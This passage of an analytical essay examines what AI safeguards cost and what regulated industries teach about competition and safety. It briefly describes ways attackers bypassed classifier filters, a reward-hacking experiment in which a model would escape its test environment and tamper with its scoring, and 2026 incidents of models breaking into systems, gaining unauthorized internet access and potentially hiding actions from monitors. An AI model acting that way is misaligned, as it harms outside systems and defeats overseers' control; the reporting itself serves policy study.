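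They found that attackers could defeat the first filters by scattering a forbidden question through a piece of computer code, or by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". They therefore built a filter that reads the question and the answer together, which was more robust but cost half as much again. Two further changes brought the cost down. A cheap filter now screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a better one. The cheapest first check reads the main model's internal activity, which the computer has already calculated. Multiplying the published ratios gives a rough cost for each step:

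| Design | Change in cost from the previous design | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers (2025) | | 23.7% |
| One filter that reads both together | 1.5 times as much | about 36% |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious exchanges | 5.4 times less | about 7% |
| First check reads the model's internal activity | 8 times less | about 1% |

The last figure matches the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Much of the saving had little to do with safety research, since an updated filter model and more efficient software alone cut the cost of running the better filter to a third. Wrongful refusals fell to 0.05% of harmless requests, or one in 2,000.

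The filters also became harder to beat. Testers spent 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on all the test questions. These results are Anthropic's account of its own product, and earlier test results had looked good until someone tried harder to beat the filters. The first filters held for five days in a public trial in 2025 before four participants got through. Experts working outside Anthropic's paid testing programme also beat the intermediate design in the third row of the table, though only with much effort and automated tools.

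Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has monitored its most capable models while they train and take tests with tools such as web access. As in Anthropic's design, detectors that use little computing check everything and pass concerns on to detectors that use more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. This is many times the share that Anthropic's latest filters use, probably because a monitor has to follow long sequences of actions and look for many kinds of misconduct. The share may fall as OpenAI gains experience, but it has published only this figure.

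### The cost nobody can measure

Nobody has a comparable estimate of what it would take to avoid hidden misalignment, the possibility that a model has aims its developers did not intend and behaves well while they are watching. Anthropic could make such an estimate for its filters because it could count the attacks they stopped, but hidden aims can't be counted. It is therefore unknown how much work would remove them, or whether the work already done has removed any.

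The closest evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that a model could cheat on or had already cheated on. In simulations, this model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations.

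The experiment suggests that checking training tasks is worth the expense. But it tested only cheating, and Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misalignment. The simulations also used behaviour that researchers could see, so they cannot show what a model would do if it recognized a test.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies took steps in 2026 that slowed their own work:

| When | What the company did | What came before |
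|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview | Staff saw the model learning to game its training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work | Its checks could not keep up with new tasks, and it expected well-resourced attackers to target Mythos |
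| By mid-August | OpenAI paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run | Its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and it found that its unreleased Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking |
| August | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and its riskier training for several weeks | Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests |
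| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |

The last row is based on a Reuters report of a Wall Street Journal article. The dates of the September pause come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

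All three training pauses since July followed an incident, but OpenAI's August pause was also prompted by concern about what its Astra model could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in and suggested that no leading developer had previously slowed one of its own models over hacking ability. Because OpenAI gives both reasons together, we can't tell whether it would have paused over Astra's capabilities alone.

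Anthropic's steps in February and April came before its incidents, and some slowed its work. During the April freeze it found problems with more than 10% of the training tasks in use. Its product teams also stopped work on most new features. These steps are the best evidence that a developer will give up speed without first being publicly embarrassed. But Anthropic described them in a post on 31 August, a month after the incidents, when it had good reason to show that it had been careful. In the same post, it acknowledged that the checks missed flawed tasks and that the security work overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened.

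None of these pauses stopped all development. OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it meant to release. Anthropic stopped only its riskier training tasks. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount, and neither company has said how much business it lost. The two companies paused within weeks of each other, which limited what either could lose to the other.

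Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but six months later it still paused for a few weeks after an incident, when employees, customers and governments were paying attention. A longer pause, with no incident to prompt it and a rival close to overtaking the company, would be a harder test of whether it would pause without a pledge.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

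OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after setting its own agents to look for ways out of their test environments. The agents found several, which OpenAI says it repaired. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that test AI systems for safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this.

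### What the law requires

GovAI describes the frameworks that developers had already adopted as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

The European Union's AI Act has set duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the largest risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw the model from the market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

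The American laws are weaker and come from the states. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, summarises them:

- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. They must also follow the framework, and a violation can cost up to $1 million.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.
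- Illinois will require an independent audit of compliance every year from 2028.

Each of these laws is closer to a management-system standard than to an equipment mandate, because the developer largely decides what its framework contains. A developer can therefore reduce what it must comply with by promising less. California's act was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and did not prevent the change. Anthropic meets the legal requirements with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

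No federal statute imposes such duties. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which nobody checked, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

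The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado replaced its own, broader AI act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would originally have stopped states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers.

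The November elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. California proposed further legislation on 18 November, including safety and security standards for developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

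### Forecast costs with no outcomes yet

The European Commission published the best-known official forecast of what AI rules will cost with its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. The forecast covered high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. For an average system priced at €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9% of the price. The rules for high-risk uses have not yet taken effect, so the forecast can't yet be compared with actual costs. It also doesn't cover general-purpose models, because legislators added the rules for them later.

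California's act has applied for less than a year and New York's has yet to take effect, so it is too early to measure reliably what either costs. The direct cost is probably small for a large developer, because it is mainly staff time for writing documents and reporting incidents and does not grow with use of the model. Neither act requires filters like Anthropic's or monitoring like OpenAI's. The safeguards with the largest published costs are therefore still voluntary, and a competitor could legally omit them in much of the United States.

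## What the history does and does not tell us about AI developers

AI developers in much of the United States may still leave out the most expensive safeguards, so people have looked to older industries for hints about how competition will affect safety. Two early attempts reached quite different conclusions.

Will Hunt's 2020 report on AI in aviation was the more hopeful. According to a summary by Gupta (2020), *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt found little evidence that competition would push aviation firms into using AI recklessly. Airlines have very thin profits, which gives them good reason to automate quickly. Yet the industry first tried AI on jobs such as planning routes and predicting repairs, and did not give it full control of a flight. Firms invested in testing on their own initiative and were open about their mistakes. When an Airbus advertisement hinted that its planes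 were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it, because frightened passengers avoid all airlines.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, were more worried in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that AI developers have the same reasons to be careful as other firms, but that those reasons are weaker because customers can't judge the systems, harm often falls on other people, and few laws apply. If being first is worth a lot, each developer gains by spending less on safety than its rivals.

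They also worked out when a developer would be careful anyway. The table shows what one developer earns, using invented numbers:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer is careless | 12 | 5 |

Here a careless developer does better than a careful one, by 2 if its rival is careful and by 3 if its rival is careless. If fines, lawsuits and lost customers cost a careless developer 2.5, being careful is the better choice when the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If they cost more than 3, being careful is always better. Askell and colleagues list trust between developers as one of five things that make cooperation easier, but in this example it helps only when the penalties are between 2 and 3. They also caution that being first may be worth less than people assume, because latecomers can learn from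 the leader.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hunt studied firms that the FAA had regulated for decades and that faced large penalties for carelessness, so his findings are better evidence that strict rules work than that firms are careful by nature. The Boeing 737 MAX also complicates his argument. MCAS was not AI, but it was automation that Boeing rushed into service. Gupta rightly cites the crashes as proof that such errors are very expensive for firms, but Boeing bore those costs only after 346 people had died.

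Later writers disagree about whether to compare AI with these industries at all. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns of an "analogy trap" because it sees AI systems, unlike older products, as actors whose effects no single person fully predicts or controls. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the bigger mistake is to treat AI as alien and ignore decades of research on accidents. It is more useful to judge each comparison separately, since one that fails for crash tests may hold for auditors. People draw at least five lessons from these industries, and each has its own weak points.

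### Cheap safety spreads and expensive safety waits

This lesson is wrong if "cheap" refers only to what a feature costs. A pair of seat belts cost about 1% of the price of a 1956 Ford, and most buyers still went without them. Anthropic's first filters against dangerous questions added almost 24% to the cost of running its model, and the company used them though no law required it. The lesson works better if "cheap" is relative to what buyers will pay and what accidents cost the firm. But that version is nearly true by definition, and it is useful only if we can tell which AI safeguards customers would pay for.

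Whether a developer will invest in safety without a law often depends on who would be hurt. A company that buys an AI system will pay to stop it from deleting the company's own files, but has much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is dangerous, where bias harms the defendant and not the buyer. They also describe Microsoft's position on facial recognition, where safeguards against abuse might cost a developer more than they brought in. Microsoft did not want to go first, so it asked for a law that would make every company invest in them.

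The buyer may not notice the harm. Kroll and colleagues describe software that selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but still missed the problem. Correcting the measure might have been cheap, but no customer would pay to correct a fault that nobody had noticed.

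Anthropic's filters are the best evidence against the lesson, because they are expensive and mostly protect outsiders. This is consistent with Askell and colleagues, who treat the purely profit-seeking firm as a worst case and point out that people who work at AI companies care what their products do. But the filters cover a narrow set of questions, mainly about weapons, and Anthropic soon found a much cheaper design. It also dropped its more expensive promise, the pledge to pause. So developers have done more than the lesson would lead us to expect, but not enough to overturn it.

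The lesson also assumes that safety comes in parts that a firm can buy and fit. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety belongs to the whole system, including the users, the staff and the pressure they work under. An AI model can pass its tests and have a working filter, and still do harm because a hospital has given one nurse the job of catching all its mistakes. Nobody can price the fix for that the way they can price a seat belt. If Kroll and colleagues are right, competition may lead developers to provide filters and test scores fairly readily but put off less visible safety work.

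### Costs shrink once everyone must pay

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, uses seat belts to make this case. Belt laws did not make American carmakers less competitive or cars unaffordable, and belts do not make a car less useful. The filters seem to support the same conclusion, since they became far cheaper in about a year.

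However, the cost of the filters fell without a law. Anthropic had its own commercial reasons to cut it, and much of the saving came from better software. The filters are therefore good evidence that safeguards get cheaper, but no evidence that a mandate causes the drop. The older record is mixed too. When rules told firms what to do, without permits or charges, American regulators underestimated the unit cost slightly more often than they overestimated it.

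Some safety work doesn't get much cheaper with practice. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is more like strengthening car roofs than making air bags, because every new model needs its own tests, and new models arrive every few months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes the system. They want auditors to automate as much as possible, which might lower the cost, but no one has yet shown by how much.

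A better argument for the lesson rests on competition rather than learning curves. Much of what a careful developer gives up is its position relative to competitors. A company that spends two extra months testing a model falls two months behind, but if every company must spend those months, nobody falls behind, and only the cost of the tests and the wait for customers remain. A mandate could therefore remove most of what a developer loses by delaying as soon as it took effect.

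This works only if the mandate binds everyone. A Japanese carmaker that wants to sell cars in the United States must meet American standards, so belt rules never put Ford at a disadvantage at home. Bommasani and colleagues concede that a government can enforce rules on belts or buildings within its borders much more easily than rules on computing. Askell and colleagues add that AI companies can relocate easily, so governments might compete to attract them with weaker rules.

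The European Union's answer is to regulate any powerful model offered in its market, wherever the developer is based, as import rules do for cars. Few large developers would want to give up European customers. But a developer that has to delay a release in Europe can keep training its next model and sell the current one elsewhere, and border checks can't stop a model once its developer has published the files for download. The argument about delay therefore holds for a worldwide rule, but gets weaker with every major developer the rule leaves out.

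### A legal minimum lets firms compete without a collapse in safety

American airlines are the main evidence for this lesson, because they competed hard on fares after 1978 and flying did not become more dangerous. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) says that regulation helped make aviation more than 1,000 times safer, but also that the harms from AI are different in kind.

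Drug companies are a useful second case because they also gain a great deal by being first. Askell and colleagues ask why such companies don't race to the bottom on safety, and conclude that regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the same explanation and says AI lacks all three. Most AI products need no approval before sale, liability law is underdeveloped, and customers struggle to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

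Somebody would have to create a similar minimum for the AI industry, and that may be hard. A minimum requires a test that helps regulators predict how the product will behave. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar et al., 2025) argues that AI has no such test. Engineers understand the physics of a crash, so a car that protects its occupants at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. There is no comparable theory for predicting how a language model will respond to a question that testers didn't ask.

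To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests from a standard safety test and wrote each one in 20 ways, changing details such as punctuation and capital letters but not the meaning. They gave all of them to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the wording, and for one by as much as 20%. One model refused to list methods of suicide in response to one version of a request but listed them in response to another. The models were fairly small and the judge probably made some mistakes, so these figures may not apply to the strongest systems now on sale. But attackers have got around Anthropic's filters by rephrasing questions, so the problem is not confined to small models.

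Stanovsky and colleagues overrate crash tests, though. In real crashes, air bags reduced an unbelted person's risk of death by less than half of what NHTSA had forecast from dummy tests, and they killed some children. The air bag rule survived because the government could count the deaths, find the cause and change the test. Regulators can do the same for some AI harms, such as successful break-ins, but not for a hidden aim that a model has not yet acted on.

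A weak minimum standard may also do more harm than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, presumably because the first company leaves more of the work to the second. Suitable standards for both companies give better results than no regulation. Nobody has tested these findings on real firms.

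This history can fairly be read as an argument for a better legal minimum. Commuter airlines are an encouraging example, since the FAA tightened their rules in the year fare competition began and their death rate fell by more than half. But the FAA had specific requirements to tighten, and new technology was already making the fleet safer. The state AI laws largely let each developer choose its own minimum.

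### Standards that firms assess for themselves drift in their favour

A bank saves money when it estimates its own risk as low, outsiders can seldom prove the estimate wrong, and the bank's staff have little reason to look for mistakes in it. These three conditions are enough to make the estimates drift downward, even if everyone involved is honest.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in the 737 MAX, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are on the same path. Every model released without a catastrophe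 makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, and the companies define, run and enforce the tests themselves.

Kroll and colleagues add the case of Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test showing that higher interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

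These are all famous failures, and anyone who searched the files of a company that never had an accident would probably find ignored warnings there too. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift happens, not how often it ends badly. The German banks are better evidence because we can compare their loans, and they underestimated defaults only on those where a low estimate saved them capital.

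The fact that AI developers have sometimes reported findings that cost them money is harder to dismiss. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra partly because it thought the model might be exceptionally good at hacking. Banks short of capital did the opposite. But an AI company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, while no bank attracts business by announcing that its loans are bad. We should therefore expect more drift in developers' claims about their safeguards than in their claims about their models' abilities. The little evidence we have fits this, since METR and Redwood Research found that agents could have hidden actions from OpenAI's monitors.

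Other writers have described what such drift might look like. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that developers are tempted to comply with their own policies only superficially. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is about military uses, accuses developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace engineers' established methods and terms with vaguer ones of their own, so that the standard changes as well as how developers score against it.

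The usual remedy is to bring in outsiders. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose that developers document their safety work in ways borrowed partly from nuclear energy and aviation software, which would make it easier to establish liability after an accident. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing audits with four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but no one yet knows how to do that. Brundage works at an institute devoted to such audits, so he is not a neutral judge of them, but he and his colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that another body audit the auditors. Outside certification of the chemical industry's safety code had no measurable effect on accidents, which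 justifies these precautions.

Most of the differences between AI and banking make the problem worse. Bad loans eventually default and can be counted, but a mistaken judgment about an AI model may not be discovered before the developer replaces the model. The next judgment may rest on the same mistake.

### Rules follow disasters

The 2020 law on aircraft certification followed the 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA required fire protection in cargo holds only after 110 people died on a ValuJet flight. In *Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) sees it as a strength of aviation that one operator's failure leads to mandatory changes for all the others. He notes that US airlines had no passenger deaths in 10 of the last 15 years, and he wants driverless taxi companies to learn from each other in the same way. It would be reassuring if AI followed this pattern, because the first serious accident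 would lead to rules that prevent another.

The claim that safety laws follow disasters is only partly true. American seat belt laws followed a steady rise in road deaths rather than a single crash, and the government proposed air bags because people weren't wearing their belts. Europe and California passed laws on powerful AI models before any disaster.

A disaster may also lead to no new rule. Bommasani and colleagues describe the first computer worm to spread across the internet, which a graduate student released in 1988. It compromised 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day, partly because the internet's designers had built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. The government prosecuted the student but did little about the network's design. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were very hard to remove.

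The reassuring reading of this history depends on a disaster that people survive, notice and can repair. When the FAA grounded the MAX, every aircraft stayed on the ground until Boeing had fixed it. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. That would work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded. Askell and colleagues point out that liability is limited too, because a company can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does little to discourage a risk that could cost far more than the company is worth. They think protection against irreversible harm has to come before release.

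Some people hope that forecasts can lead to action before a disaster does. Bommasani and colleagues show that evidence can come before harm by citing the climate models that oil companies built from the 1960s to the 1980s, which predicted global warming quite accurately. But those forecasts did not lead to prompt action, partly because the companies publicly stressed the uncertainty. A forecast probably needs to come from outside the industry, or at least be open to outside checks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes a stricter approach from nuclear regulation called affirmative safety, which would require a developer to show that certain risks are below a set limit. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas before the Challenger launch, engineers were in effect asked to prove that launching was unsafe.

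Near misses are a more realistic substitute. According to the University of North Dakota article, anyone who works in aviation can report a safety problem anonymously and without punishment, and scientists search the reports for patterns that come before accidents. AI had near misses in 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Developers paused some of their work and signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no law by early December. So near misses have changed what companies do for a few weeks at a time, and we don't know whether they can change the law.

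Speed matters more for AI than it did for cars. About seven years passed between the first Volvo with a three-point belt and the 1966 Act, and Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI. Developers may replace a model several times before legislators pass a law in response to an accident it caused.

### How well each lesson survives

The table ranks the lessons from the one that survives best to the one that survives worst:

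| Lesson | The difference that matters most for AI | Its effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessed standards drift | Outsiders often can't count the errors afterwards | Makes drift more likely |
| Cheap safety spreads, expensive safety waits | Much of the harm falls on people other than the customer | Makes waiting more likely |
| Rules follow disasters | Some harms can't be repaired | Leaves it partly true as history, but dangerous as a plan |
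| Costs shrink once everyone must pay | Models cross borders easily | Limits it to safeguards that get cheaper anyway, unless nearly every country takes part |
| A legal minimum prevents a collapse | Tests before release say little about behaviour afterwards | Removes the condition that made it work for airlines |

The top two lessons are reasons to expect trouble, and the bottom two are reassuring. Firms cut corners when nobody can see the result or when someone else is harmed by it, and both conditions are more common with AI than with cars or aircraft. The reassuring lessons come from industries where products changed slowly, and inspectors could test them and then count the deaths they caused.

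I put self-assessment first because the German loan data come closest to an experiment, while most of the other lessons rest on histories with several possible explanations. The order of the middle three is more debatable. Someone who expected a worldwide agreement on testing would put the lesson about costs second, because the argument about delay would then apply in full. The lesson about a legal minimum is last because it depends on the most things that AI does not have yet, but a test that reliably predicted how a model behaves after release would strengthen it the most.
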